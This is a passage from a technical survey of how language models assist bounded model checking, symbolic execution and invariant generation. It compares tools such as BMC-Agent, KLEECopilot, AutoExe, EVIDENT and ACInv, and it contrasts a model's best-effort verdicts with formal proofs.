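Another experiment tried the same invariants with a different checker. Lemur, the tool that turns unproved candidates into new goals, had generated invariants for 65 of the programs and verified 38. The modified ESBMC, given the invariants from Lemur's first call to its model, verified 36 of those 38 and six others. The net gain of four programs suggests that replacing the loop can make better use of the same invariants, but the gain is small and the two tools ran on different hardware.

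Vampire also allows invariants that cover whole arrays. One test program adds two arrays of 100,000 elements, and the model immediately proposed the invariant that every element processed so far equals the sum of the corresponding inputs. Vampire proved this invariant, while SeaHorn, UAutomizer and unmodified ESBMC failed on the program. But Vampire cannot reason about bit vectors, which limits what ESBMC ibmc can prove about machine integers that overflow.

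### BMC-Agent: what remains bounded

Most real software has no specification for a checker to use. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models both to write specifications and to decide how to apply the checker. Its system, BMC-Agent, combines CBMC, ESBMC or Kani with several language model agents that can inspect code and use tools. It checks each function separately. It can also replace a called function with a stub that may return any value the function's contract allows, which keeps the formulas small.

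The agents and the other tools divide the work as follows:

| Task | What the agent does | What limits or tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Proposes a precondition and postcondition | The model checker tests the function against them within the bound |
| Settings | Chooses the loop bounds, time limit and optional checks | The system uses default settings if the proposal fails |
| Stubs | Chooses which called functions to replace | A fixed rule keeps certain small functions in full |
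| Reproduction | Writes a program to trigger the violation | The system compiles and runs it |
| Realism | Judges whether the violation could occur in the deployed system | Fixed rules first reject known kinds of false alarm |
| Refinement | Proposes a tighter contract | A guard tests the change, and the model checker runs again |

Sun and colleagues illustrate the process with a function that reads four bytes from an address p. The agent first proposes the precondition that p must not be null. CBMC finds a violation in which p points to fewer than four readable bytes. None of the function's known callers can produce this case, so the agent tightens the precondition to require four readable bytes. CBMC then finds no violation, and the callers must meet the new condition.

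Tightening a precondition can also hide a real bug. A precondition that no input satisfies would remove every violation, since the checker would have no runs to examine. The guard tests whether some input still satisfies the contract. It also uses the solver to check that the known callers never break the new condition or, if the change is to a stub, that the real function never does. On VibeOS, an operating system written largely by a language model, BMC-Agent went through 611 rounds of refinement and rejected 95 proposed changes. The guard does not protect callers outside the code BMC-Agent examined. The four-byte function can still read out of bounds if another program passes it a short buffer.

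When CBMC finds no violation, BMC-Agent records the function as "verified clean". This means the selected properties hold up to the chosen loop bounds, for inputs that meet the inferred precondition and with the stubs in place. Sun and colleagues describe the results as bounded. An agent chooses the loop bounds, and neither the fallback to default settings nor the rule about stubs checks whether those bounds cover every iteration. If a function's unwinding assertion passed, its result would no longer be limited by the loop bounds, but it would still depend on the contract and the stubs.

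The violations that BMC-Agent reports are easier to confirm. The system first replaces the stubs with the real functions and repeats the check, then tests whether each caller could supply the bad input. It also tries to reproduce the fault by running the code. Its judgement of whether a violation is realistic is weaker evidence, because no solver confirms it. On 47 VibeOS functions, the full system found 11 confirmed bugs. It found seven without the reproduction step, two with fixed settings in place of the agent's choices, and only one without the realism judgement.

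On 29 Linux driver programs with a known reachable error, CBMC alone found 10 of the errors, and BMC-Agent using CBMC found 18. BMC-Agent declared none of the 29 safe, while ESBMC with k-induction wrongly declared one safe. CBMC already handled 27 tasks from an Amazon code library well, proving 18 of the 20 safe programs safe and finding all seven bugs, and adding BMC-Agent's agents made no difference.

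By November 23, 2026, Linux maintainers had merged 14 of the 42 fixes that Sun and colleagues submitted for bugs the system found, and manual review had confirmed 68 defects in 11 other projects. The system labeled many other functions "verified clean", including decoders in the encryption library OpenSSL. This result rules out violations of the selected properties only within the chosen bounds and under the inferred contracts.

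## How does path explosion limit symbolic execution, and can a language model help?

A bounded model checker puts every path up to its bound into one large formula. A symbolic executor instead follows the paths one at a time, so each formula is smaller, but there can be too many paths to finish.

### One program, four paths

In this program, x can be any integer:

```
y = 2 * x
if y > 10:
    y = y - 10
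if x < 8:
    y = y + 1
assert y != 6
```

The executor gives x the symbolic value a, so y becomes 2a. At the first `if`, it uses an SMT solver to check whether 2a > 10 and 2a ≤ 10 are each possible. Both are, so it forks, making two copies of the program's state and adding a different condition to each. The conditions collected along a path form its path condition. According to *Efficient Symbolic Execution of Software under Fault Attacks* (2025), a state in KLEE, a widely used symbolic executor for C and C++, consists of a place in the program, a path condition and the symbolic contents of memory.

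The second `if` could split each copy again, which would give four paths:

| Path condition | y at the assertion | Can y be 6? |
|---|---|---|
| 2a > 10 and a < 8 | 2a − 9 | no, because 2a − 9 is odd |
| 2a > 10 and a ≥ 8 | 2a − 10 | yes, if a = 8 |
| 2a ≤ 10 and a < 8 | 2a + 1 | no, because 2a + 1 is odd |
| 2a ≤ 10 and a ≥ 8 | – | no such a exists |

The executor drops the last path as soon as the solver finds its condition unsatisfiable. On the second path, the solver returns a = 8, and running the program with x = 8 confirms that the assertion fails.

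If the program asserted y ≠ 4 instead, the solver would return "unsat" on all three remaining paths. Since no other paths exist, this would prove the assertion for every integer x.

### Counting the paths

Each independent branch doubles the number of paths. Thirty such branches give 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, paths, which would take about 12 days to explore at 1,000 paths a second. Forty would take about 35 years. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (Bailey and Nicholas, 2025) gives the example of a function that tests each input byte in its own `if`, a pattern common in file parsers and device drivers.

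Loops make this worse, because each possible number of iterations is a separate path. The loop `while i < n` can stop after zero iterations, one, two and so on, so it has infinitely many paths if n has no upper limit. If the loop body also contains a branch that depends on new input, k iterations can produce 2ᵏ paths. A loop that checks each character of a 30-character string can therefore produce as many paths as 30 separate `if` statements.

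### What KLEE does, and what it costs

Tools such as KLEE have several ways to keep the search manageable:

| Measure | What the tool does | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | Stops at a limit on time, memory, path length or loop iterations | Misses anything beyond the limit, such as a failure on iteration 1,000 |
| Search order | Chooses which path to continue next | Nothing if the search finishes; otherwise, the paths left until last go unexplored |
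| Merging | Combines paths that meet at the same line | No paths are lost, but the formulas get harder and the solver may time out |
| Fixed values | Replaces a symbol with one number | Misses failures at all other values |

In the example, merging after the first `if` would leave one state in which y is 2a − 10 if 2a > 10 and 2a otherwise. Fixing x at 3 would leave a single path, but the executor would miss the failure at x = 8.

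These measures often leave most of a program unexplored. In *Directed Symbolic Execution for Vulnerability Discovery*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran KLEE on 12 open-source programs with a limit of ten hours and 16 GB of memory per run. Their own search method covered the most lines on 11 of the 12. Their published figures imply that it reached an average of about 2,500 lines per program, or roughly 4% of the average program's length of about 63,000 lines.

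A partial search like this can show that a violation exists by finding one failing path, but ruling out violations requires covering every path or summarising the unexplored ones in a way that includes all their possible results.

### Letting a model order the search

It is safer to use a language model to suggest which parts of a program KLEE should explore first than to replace KLEE with the model. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Symbolic Execution Output Like KLEE?* (2025), GPT-4o was about 20% accurate at reproducing KLEE-like output for 100 C programs.

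Chen and colleagues' tool, KLEECopilot, prompts a model to mark lines where input could cause a memory error or arithmetic overflow. KLEE then continues the path that is the fewest steps from a marked line. If a path is inside a loop with no marked lines, KLEECopilot prioritizes leaving the loop. After 35 million instructions without reaching new code, it switches to choosing paths at random.

The model's marks affect only the order of the search. KLEE still has to produce an input for each path, and Chen and colleagues run that input on a copy of the program with sanitizers, which report memory errors and suspicious arithmetic. A bad mark cannot create a false violation, but it can lead KLEE to spend the ten hours on other paths before it reaches a real one.

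On 11 programs, KLEECopilot found 87 distinct violations. Two strategies that don't use a language model found fewer: KLEE's built-in random-path strategy found 81, and EMPC, a recent search method, found 70. Among the five best strategies, KLEECopilot found seven violations that the other four missed, and depth-first search found six such violations. Some of those six were in recursive code that the model had not marked, so KLEECopilot gave it low priority.

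The choice of model mattered more than its size. Four of the seven models tested led to 87 violations. The other three led to only 54 to 60, fewer than random-path found without any model. Marking code at random gave 61 and marking nothing gave 60, so the weaker models' marks did not help.

Many of the 87 violations may also be harmless, such as an overflow that never leads to a memory error. Chen and colleagues reported 18 of the 87 to the programs' developers, who confirmed 12 and fixed nine.

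### Crossing a loop or a function call once

A proved loop invariant can make an otherwise endless search finish, because the executor can use the invariant in place of the loop, as ESBMC ibmc does, and continue with the code after it. A better search order cannot do this because it does not reduce the number of paths.

Proved function summaries, such as the contracts that ESBMC used for ML-KEM, do the same for function calls. If a function has 64 paths and a program calls it three times, the executor may have to explore 64³ = 262,144 combinations of paths. With a summary, it can treat each call as a single step.

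*Automated Synthesis of Formally Verified Multi-Abstraction Function Summaries* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents ARSPG, a tool that generates such summaries for C functions. When its symbolic executor reaches a loop, ARSPG executes the loop body once on symbolic values to determine how each variable changes. It then generates a template containing most of the invariant and leaves blanks for a language model to fill in.

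One of their examples contains a loop that adds up consecutive integers, with a counter i, a running total called sum and a limit n. The template has three parts:

1. n keeps the value it had before the loop, because the loop body never changes it.
2. If the loop condition is false at the start, every variable keeps its starting value.
3. If the loop runs, i and sum satisfy a condition that the model has to supply.

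A suitable answer for the third part would include sum = i·(i − 1)/2 and a range for i. The verifier Frama-C checks the completed invariant, and ARSPG sends any errors back to the model. If some clauses still fail after several repairs, ARSPG deletes them.

Yang and colleagues tested the parts of this design on 80 programs with loops. On the first attempt, the model alone found an adequate invariant for 15 programs. With templates and other information from symbolic execution, it found one for 26, and the full system, including repairs, found one for all 80. Their choice of programs may partly explain the perfect score. On a harder suite with multiple and nested loops, the full system with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model they tested, solved 63% of the programs on the first attempt.

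Summarising a function is harder than proving a given assertion, because without a target the tool must work out which facts matter. To measure the effect of removing the target, Yang and colleagues hid the postconditions of a set of simple programs. ARSPG's first-attempt success rate with GPT-4o fell only from 87% to 81%, which suggests that the templates capture most of what the model would otherwise infer from the target.

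ARSPG verified summaries of complete functions for 29 of 51 programs, compared with 31 reported for AutoSpec, an earlier tool that also uses a language model. ARSPG cannot handle recursive functions and often lacks necessary information about nested loops.

A precise summary can also move the path explosion into the solver instead of removing it. One function from the aerospace program Sun Search has six `if` statements, and its exact summary lists the results of all 64 paths. ARSPG can derive shorter summaries from the exact one, for example that the function leaves its three inputs unchanged and stores a maximum at least as large as each of them. These shorter summaries are easier to use but may be too weak to prove a later assertion.

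### Loops over linked lists

The invariants so far describe numbers, but much real code follows pointers through lists and trees, where the executor also has to track which memory cells are connected. In *Towards General Loop Invariant Generation*, Liu, Wu and colleagues collected 312 such programs into a benchmark, LIG-MM, including 187 from university courses and 83 from real systems such as the Linux kernel. The task is to prove that the programs use memory safely.

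Their tool, LLM-SE, runs the loop body several times on symbols and asks a small language model to generalise from the results. One example reverses a linked list by moving one cell at a time from the front of the old list to the front of a new one. Here, w points to the new list, v points to the cells still to be moved, and p points to the cell that was originally first. The executor records these states:

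- After one pass, w and p are the same cell, and nothing follows it.
- After two passes, w leads to p, and nothing follows p.
- After three passes, w leads to another cell, which leads to p, and nothing follows p.

The descriptions get longer with every pass, so the executor alone would never finish. The model has to recognise that each description is of a chain of cells from w to p. Under LLM-SE's invariant, either the loop has not started, or there is a chain from w to p with nothing after p, and v points to a separate list. The two lists share no memory cells, so changing one cannot damage the other. Separation logic, a logic for reasoning about memory, expresses this separation with a special form of "and".

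LLM-SE then checks the usual three conditions, using symbolic execution to run the code and a solver to compare the resulting descriptions of memory.

The model has only 350 million parameters. Liu and colleagues trained it on 200,000 automatically generated examples, in which a short description such as "a chain from w to p" had been expanded into individual cells and the model had to recover the original. The table shows how many LIG-MM programs each tool solved:

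| Tool | One attempt | Eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-SE | 38.8% | 43.0% |
| SLING, which uses recorded runs and no language model | 12.8% | 21.8% |
| GPT-4 | 12.5% | 17.7% |
| AutoSpec | 0% | 0% |

When Liu and colleagues removed the special training from LLM-SE, it solved 8.3% on the first attempt. When they also removed symbolic execution, it solved none. Symbolic execution was therefore necessary for this small model, but most of the improvement came from training it to read the executor's output. GPT-4 is an old model, so its score is weak evidence of what current models could do on these programs.

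### Checking conditions for suspected vulnerabilities

Security researchers often start with a suspected flaw and want to know whether any input can trigger it. A language model can propose conditions necessary to trigger the flaw, and a symbolic executor can look for a counterexample.

*Locus* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to speed up fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs. One known flaw in the image library libpng occurs only if a PNG file contains a colour palette. Locus's model proposes a check for a palette early in the program, so the fuzzer can abandon files without one. But if such a check is wrong, the fuzzer will throw away the inputs that trigger the flaw.

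Locus therefore uses KLEE to search for a path on which the proposed condition is false but the flaw still occurs. If KLEE finds one, the model has to revise the condition. Otherwise, Locus uses the condition, though an unexplored path might still contradict it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that path explosion and loop unrolling prevent a formal guarantee.

Even this incomplete check made a large difference. In one experiment, SelectFuzz, a fuzzer that targets a chosen part of a program, found all five flaws within 24 hours without Locus. With unchecked conditions from the model, it found only two. With conditions that had passed the KLEE check, it found all five, each faster than without Locus. Across the full benchmark, Locus made SelectFuzz 214 times faster on average, but a few extreme cases account for most of this, and the median speedup was about three times.

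In *Guiding Symbolic Execution with Static Analysis and LLMs for Vulnerability Discovery* (Shafiuzzaman, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the model also writes the program that KLEE examines. The tool, SAILOR, starts with warnings from a static analyser, which scans code for suspicious patterns without running it. For each warning, the model writes a harness, a small program that sets up the necessary data and calls the suspicious code. The harness also states the condition for the flaw, such as copying more bytes than the destination can hold. If KLEE finds values that trigger an error, SAILOR runs the project's original code with those values.

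SAILOR began with 87,385 warnings from ten projects. KLEE triggered errors for 1,345 of them. Of these, 421 led to crashes in the original code, which Shafiuzzaman and colleagues count as 379 different vulnerabilities. The rest, more than two-thirds of KLEE's errors, did not reproduce. Some may have come from unrealistic harnesses, and others may have needed a setup that the test could not recreate, such as a valid open database.

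An attacker cannot always cause a crash that a test reproduces. In the paper's main example, the harness creates a 16-byte destination and requires the program to copy more than 16 bytes into it. KLEE chooses 17, and the original function crashes when tested with the same data. The crash shows that the function lacks protection against such data, but not that any input file could make the rest of the program produce it.

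A warning that KLEE does not confirm may still point to a real flaw. SAILOR labels a warning "likely false positive" if KLEE reaches the suspicious line but triggers no error after 15 more revisions of the harness, and "inconclusive" if the model runs out of turns. To limit the number of paths, the harness reduces any loop around the suspicious line to a single pass, so KLEE can miss an error that needs a second pass. None of the harnesses for the encryption library OpenSSL compiled, so all 3,977 warnings were left undecided.

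To dismiss a warning safely, a tool must show that no path leads to the error. For example, the tool in *Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis* (2025) uses a language model to extract the conditions along a suspected path and translate them for Z3, which can then show that they contradict each other. If the model extracts or translates a condition incorrectly, the tool may dismiss a real bug.

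Measuring how often this kind of mistake happens requires warnings whose status is already known. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, used 200 warnings about Android drivers, 40 of them confirmed bugs and 160 false alarms. Their tool, EVIDENT, also has a model write a harness, but instead of a symbolic executor it uses Frama-C's abstract interpreter, which covers all paths through the harness at once.

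A harness can hide a bug by excluding the input that triggers it. One audio driver checks that a 64-bit number is no greater than 16, then stores it in a 32-bit variable. The number −(2³² − 17) passes the check because it is negative, but its last 32 bits represent 17, so the program writes past the end of a 16-element array. A model might reasonably write a harness that limits the input to values between 0 and 16. The interpreter would then correctly find no error in the harness, but the bug would remain in the driver.

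EVIDENT therefore requires numeric inputs to cover the full range of their type. It also checks that the harness does not narrow that range later and that the analysis reaches the suspicious line. With four models, it dismissed 78 to 102 of the 160 false alarms and none of the 40 real bugs. These checks catch common mistakes but do not prove that the harness includes every relevant run. A sample of 40 bugs is also too small to rule out a miss rate of a few per cent.

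When GPT-5.5 made the final decision itself, it dismissed 11 to 18 of the 40 bugs, depending on the method. Its accuracy was still 2 to 5.5 percentage points higher than EVIDENT's, because it also dismissed more false alarms. Accuracy is a poor measure here because it weighs both kinds of error equally, and leaving a bug in the driver is worse than having a developer spend time on a false alarm.

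## How does a language model's best-effort verdict differ from a proof?

The harm that a language model's mistake can do depends on the model's job. In KLEECopilot, a badly chosen line only makes KLEE explore the wrong path first. When GPT-5.5 decided which driver warnings to dismiss, its mistakes hid real bugs. The main jobs compare as follows:

| The model's job | Effect of a mistake | What can catch the mistake |
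|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to search first | The search takes longer and may run out of time before it reaches a fault | Nothing has to, if the search finishes |
| Proposing an invariant or a test input | The proposal fails its check | A solver or a run of the program |
| Ruling out a path or a warning | A real fault can disappear from the results | A proof that covers every run, if one is possible |
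| Giving the final verdict | The user gets a wrong answer | A separate check, if anyone makes one |

Some tools treat a model's output as a suggestion rather than a decision. Concolic testing runs a program on ordinary inputs, records the conditions along each path and solves for inputs that would take a different branch. In *Hybrid Concolic Testing with Large Language Models for Guided Path Exploration* (2026), a model ranks the branches to try and simplifies conditions that are too hard for the solver. A bad simplification may lead to an input that takes the wrong path, but the tool runs each input and records the path it actually takes. *ConcoLixir* (2026) uses a model to propose inputs at the start, when the solver fails and when the search stops reaching new code. This raised average coverage by 8.6 to 17 percentage points on three groups of Python programs, and a useless input wasted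 little more than the time to request and run it.

Ruling out a path is riskier because a mistake can hide a real bug. *Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis* describes a tool that uses a model to extract path conditions for Z3. The tool removed 72% to 96% of false alarms but also dismissed 3 of 45 real bugs. If it had moved those three to the end of the list instead, a developer might still have found them.

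### AutoExe: a model in place of the solver

Li, Meng and Duck (2025), in *Large Language Model powered Symbolic Execution*, give the model the final verdict. Their tool, AutoExe, splits a program into groups of paths and asks a language model about each group, where an ordinary symbolic executor would ask an SMT solver. One of their examples, slightly rewritten here, reads n numbers into a collection called xs:

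```
i = 1
while i <= n:
    x = read()
    if x < 0:
        xs.delete(-x)
    else:
        xs.insert(x)
    z = xs.size()
    write(z)
    i = i + 1
```

The precondition is that n is not negative, xs starts empty and `read` always returns a positive number. The postcondition is that xs has n elements at the end.

This loop has infinitely many paths if n has no upper limit, but AutoExe groups paths that cover the same statements, so a run with three insertions and a run with a million insertions belong to the same group. The loop has four possible groups: no iterations, only insertions, only deletions, or both. Any program has finitely many statements, and therefore finitely many sets of statements, so AutoExe always terminates. Path explosion can still make the number of groups impractically large.

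For each group, AutoExe cuts out the branches that the group never takes. It then removes lines that cannot affect the postcondition, such as those that compute and print z. For the group with only insertions, this leaves a short program, called a slice:

```
i = 1
while i <= n:
    x = read()
    xs.insert(x)
    i = i + 1
```

AutoExe prompts a language model to judge whether the postcondition always holds, given the precondition and the slice. If the model outputs "no" for any slice, AutoExe reports that slice as a counterexample. Otherwise it reports that the postcondition holds.

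Li and colleagues show that this decomposition is justified for a small idealised language. Every run belongs to some group, the slice for that group allows the run, and the deleted lines don't affect the postcondition. So if the postcondition holds for every slice, it holds for the whole program. For real C, Java and Python, AutoExe uses approximate parsing and dependency analysis, so it could delete a line that affects the postcondition, such as one that changes a variable through a pointer.

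The model's answer about each slice is the weaker part. A deductive verifier would require an invariant for the loop above, such as "xs has i − 1 elements and i ≤ n + 1", and check that every iteration preserves it. AutoExe doesn't require or check an invariant, so its "holds" means only that the model found no problem.

### Two wrong verdicts and a right answer

One of the paper's case studies is a Python function that takes a number written as text and rounds it to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero. The postcondition is that the result is never further from zero than the input. This is false, because 1.5 becomes 2. When GPT-4o mini was given the whole function, it answered that the postcondition always holds.

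AutoExe divided the function into slices. GPT-4o mini answered "holds" for a slice that handles inputs not ending in ".5", and "does not hold" for a slice that handles positive inputs ending in ".5". Li and colleagues describe both answers as correct, but both are wrong:

- The slice for inputs not ending in ".5" includes 1.7, which rounds to 2 and violates the postcondition.
- The other slice also assumes that the text does not contain exactly one decimal point. Text ending in ".5" would then need at least two, and Python cannot convert such text to a number. No run can follow this slice, so it contains no violation.

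AutoExe still gave the right answer for the function as a whole, which anyone can confirm by running the function on 1.5. The false "holds" is harder to notice because the model gave no input to try.

### How accurate are the verdicts?

Li and colleagues compared AutoExe with simply showing the model the whole program. They used 85 Python tasks, with the problem descriptions as postconditions, and 31 harder Python and C tasks with handwritten conditions. For each task they took the most common answer from five runs.

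| Model | 85 tasks, AutoExe | 85 tasks, whole program | 31 tasks, AutoExe | 31 tasks, whole program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 96.5% | 92.9% | 74.2% | 71.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 98.8% | 83.5% | 77.4% | 61.3% |
| Llama3.3-70B | 84.7% | 82.4% | 87.1% | 71.0% |
| Phi-4-14B | 87.1% | 84.7% | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 100% | 96.5% | 61.3% | 54.8% |
| Gemma3-4B | 85.9% | 75.3% | 64.5% | 51.6% |
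| Gemma3-27B | 84.7% | 89.4% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Average | 91.1% | 86.4% | 72.4% | 65.9% |

The decomposition helped most models, but Gemma3-27B did worse with it on both sets. On the harder set, the average gain was two tasks out of 31. DeepSeek-R1-70B judged all 85 tasks in the other set correctly but only 19 of the 31 in the harder one, so a high score on one set of programs is a poor predictor of the score on another.

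These percentages also combine false "holds" verdicts with false "does not hold" verdicts, which have different consequences. The 85 programs are solutions to published programming problems, so most of the postconditions are probably true. If so, a model that always answered "holds" would score well without detecting any faults.

The slices helped more with large programs. Li and colleagues tested two small models on five known crashes in applications for X11, a graphics system. The smallest faulty slice averaged about half a per cent of the source file's length. Each model detected three of the five faults when given the slices, one when given the whole function, and none when given the whole file. All five programs were faulty, so this test could not reveal false alarms.

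All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), newer agents did a different task, judging whether two code changes are equivalent without running them. They reached 93% accuracy, so about one verdict in 14 was still wrong.

### How errors accumulate

AutoExe can confirm a true postcondition only if the model judges every slice correctly. Suppose a program has 20 slices and each verdict is right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so AutoExe would reject a true postcondition almost two times out of three. To raise that chance to 95%, each verdict would have to be right about 99.7% of the time. In a 20-step proof, the risk of error doesn't build up this way if a sound tool has accepted each step.

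With the same errors, AutoExe would answer "does not hold" about 98% of the time for a false postcondition that only one slice violates. But the slice it reports might be a harmless one that the model misjudged, as in the rounding example.

The verdicts may not be independent, because the same model produces all of them. If it misinterprets a library function that appears in all 20 slices, all 20 verdicts may be wrong. In the extreme case where the verdicts are either all correct or all wrong, the chance that all are correct is 95% instead of 36%.

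Asking a model the same question again also helps less when its answers share mistakes. If a model is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five answers is right about 94% of the time. If it makes the same mistakes in every run, the majority is still right only 80% of the time. Li and colleagues tested EVIDENT against filters in which GPT-5.5 made the final decision. They took the majority of three runs, and those filters still dismissed real bugs.

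The EVIDENT experiments also tested GPT-5.5 with both Frama-C's results and the source code, leaving the final decision to the model. GPT-5.5 dismissed four real bugs that Frama-C had flagged, three of them because it reasoned incorrectly about C integers. It also removed four fewer false alarms than EVIDENT, which followed Frama-C's results.

A second model's judgment cannot replace a check that a computer can carry out exactly. In *NEUROTESTGEN* (2026), one model proposes a test input and another traces the code to judge whether the input follows the intended path. The second model may make the same mistake as the first. Since the input consists of concrete values, running the program, where possible, would determine whether the input follows that path.

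### "Here is an input" and "no input exists"

*Python Symbolic Execution with LLM-powered Code Generation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents LLM-Sym, a symbolic executor that uses a language model as a fallback solver. Python is difficult for symbolic executors because variables have no declared types and lists can change length. LLM-Sym therefore uses GPT-4o-mini to infer the types and translate each path, line by line, into code for Z3. If the code still does not run after three repairs, the model has to solve the path without Z3. It either proposes an input or outputs "UNSAT", meaning that no input can follow the path. After an "UNSAT", LLM-Sym moves on to other paths.

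Wang and colleagues tested it on 111 paths through 50 short programs. In one experiment, it produced 97 test inputs, and running them showed which ones followed the intended path:

| Source of the input | Inputs produced | Inputs that followed the path |
|---|---|---|
| Z3, using the model's translation | 74 | 54 |
| The model alone | 23 | 11 |

The runs showed that the other 32 inputs were wrong. LLM-Sym produced no input for the remaining 14 paths and reported them as unsatisfiable. All 14 reports were false, because Wang and colleagues had collected every path from a real run. In ordinary use, nobody would know that those paths could be executed, and any fault on them would go unnoticed.

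Using Z3 does not remove this danger if a model writes the formula. In one failed example, the loop was on its second pass through a list, but the model's formula used the list element from the first pass. Z3 correctly found the formula unsatisfiable, although the program could actually take that path.

Newer models have the same difficulty with impossible paths. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?*, tested 14 models on two tasks. In the first, the models had to propose an input that would follow a given path exactly. The best model, o4-mini, succeeded on 65.6% of 509 paths, which had an average of 103 branches. In the second, the models classified 2,010 paths as possible, impossible or leading to a division by zero. Even the most precise model was right only 29% of the time when it called a path impossible.

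DeepSeek-R1 correctly labelled 96.5% of the impossible paths, but only by calling about two-thirds of all paths impossible, including many that led to a division by zero. In one example, it found the division by zero, kept reasoning about a later branch and changed its answer to "impossible". The model still reported a division by zero in 77 of the 120 faulty programs, but a tool that discarded the paths the model called impossible would have lost most of the paths that lead to one. It would be safer to explore the supposedly impossible paths last, because the tool could still reach them.

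### ACInv: a model that judges invariants

A model can also replace the invariant checker. *Enhancing Automated Loop Invariant Generation for Complex Programs with Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents ACInv, which handles programs with arrays, linked lists and other data structures. One model proposes an invariant, and a second, called the evaluator, judges whether it is correct. A third, the optimizer, tries to strengthen correct invariants and weaken incorrect ones. If an invariant remains incorrect after a fixed number of rounds, ACInv discards it.

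A loop in the video library FFmpeg counts `plane` up from 0 while it is less than `nb_planes`. ACInv first generated the invariant `0 ≤ plane < nb_planes`, which is false when the loop ends because the two variables are then equal. The evaluator detected this, and the optimizer changed `<` to `≤`. An SMT solver would have found the same fault in the preservation check, with `plane = nb_planes − 1` as the counterexample.

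Liu and colleagues left solvers and verifiers out of this process and used Frama-C only to evaluate the results. They wanted to save time and avoid tying the results to one tool, and they had seen Frama-C fail to prove some correct invariants. They expect several independent model judgements to reduce the number of errors, and they recommend ACInv for uses that tolerate some errors.

In that evaluation, ACInv with GPT-4o produced invariants sufficient to verify 34.3% of the programs with data structures, compared with 6.4% for AutoSpec, which, unlike ACInv, uses a verifier. For programs without data structures, ACInv reached 74.7% and AutoSpec 78.6%. ACInv is therefore a good source of candidate invariants for programs with data structures, but when it accepts an invariant, that is not the same kind of evidence as a proof from Frama-C.

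An invariant can also look more informative than it is. For a loop that reverses a linked list, ACInv proposed that the pointers `curr` and `old` each lead to a proper list. The two pointers are equal whenever execution reaches the loop head, so both clauses describe the unreversed part, and neither mentions `newn`, the pointer to the reversed part. Liu and colleagues nevertheless present the invariant as a formal description of both parts. An attempt to prove that the final list is correct would reveal the omission.

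A user can still run Frama-C on ACInv's output afterwards. Any invariant Frama-C accepts is then proved, and the user can keep the others marked as unconfirmed. This avoids discarding correct invariants just because Frama-C can't prove them, and it doesn't treat the evaluator's verdict as a proof.

### When is best effort worth having?

A model's verdict is easiest to justify where no formal check is available. AutoExe's main example is a small server that stores text in a linked list and receives commands over a network. To analyse it with KLEE, a developer would have to describe how the network and any missing library code behave, and limit the server's endless loop. AutoExe accepts a requirement in plain English, such as "mutx is unlocked", where mutx is a lock that protects the list. The model judged that this requirement holds, and that a stored key might be a null pointer because the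 library function `strdup` returns null if it runs out of memory.

The model can supply such facts because it has seen many programs that use common libraries. For an unfamiliar library, it has to guess from names and comments. Li and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o mini misjudged the rounding function because it considered what the code was supposed to do instead of what it did. Source code can also be misleading, as in one warning from the EVIDENT tests about a branch that looks reachable but can never run in the tested build because a configuration setting turns it off.

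A best-effort verdict is useful when it leads to something a person or tool can test, such as an input that may crash the program. It can also help a reviewer decide what to read first when there would otherwise be no analysis. It is a poor reason to close a security warning or skip a test, because investigating the warning or running the test might have shown that the verdict was wrong.

The label on a result should show whether it is a model's verdict or a proof. A "holds" from a model leaves the claim undecided in the sense used earlier, however confident the explanation sounds. A useful report would label it an unchecked model judgement, name the model, and reserve "proved" and "refuted" for checked results. EVIDENT's labels are similarly cautious. "still_a_bug" means only that Frama-C could not rule out the error, and "unresolved" means that the analysis produced no usable result. EVIDENT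 keeps the warning in both cases.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Interpretation*, enforce such labels in software. Their system, AGINT, makes a model record its evidence in a form, and fixed rules assign each entry one of four grades:

| Grade | What the entry contains |
|---|---|
| Open | No evidence yet |
| Filled | The model's explanation, with no valid source reference |
| Cited | A reference to a file and line that exist |
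| Witnessed | An observation from a run that AGINT itself carried out |

The model may still have misinterpreted the line that a "cited" entry refers to. If the model writes that it has reproduced a crash, the entry cannot rise above "cited" until AGINT runs the input and observes the crash. In a test on 475 suspected null-pointer errors, AGINT reproduced 293, compared with 253 for an agent with ordinary command-line access. The 182 errors that AGINT did not reproduce are unconfirmed but not ruled out.

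## What do theorem provers add when an SMT solver cannot decide?

Even a sound tool can leave a claim undecided, because an SMT solver may return "unknown". A developer can then add intermediate facts that split the claim into pieces small enough for the solver, or prove the claim step by step in an interactive theorem prover. Both take a lot of expert time, but language models can now do part of the work.

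### Where SMT solvers stall

Loops over arrays usually need invariants about every element processed so far. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give the example of a loop that searches an array a for the value x. It starts at i = 0, stops if a[i] is x, and otherwise adds 1 to i. Its main invariant is that x does not occur before position i. Leaving out the array bounds, the preservation condition is:

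```
     (for all k:  0 ≤ k < i      ⇒  a[k] ≠ x)
  ∧  a[i] ≠ x
  ⇒  (for all k:  0 ≤ k < i + 1  ⇒  a[k] ≠ x)
```

To prove this, the solver assumes it is false, so some index m satisfies 0 ≤ m < i + 1 and a[m] = x. It then has to apply the first line to m. That line covers every integer k, and the solver cannot try them all. Solvers therefore use triggers, which are patterns such as a[k], and substitute a value for k only when a matching term appears in the formula. Here a[m] matches. The first line then rules out a[m] = x if m < i, and the second line rules it out if m = i. In harder conditions, the term needed for the proof may never appear, so the solver stops without an answer. Or each substitution may create new terms that trigger more substitutions, so the solver runs until the timeout.

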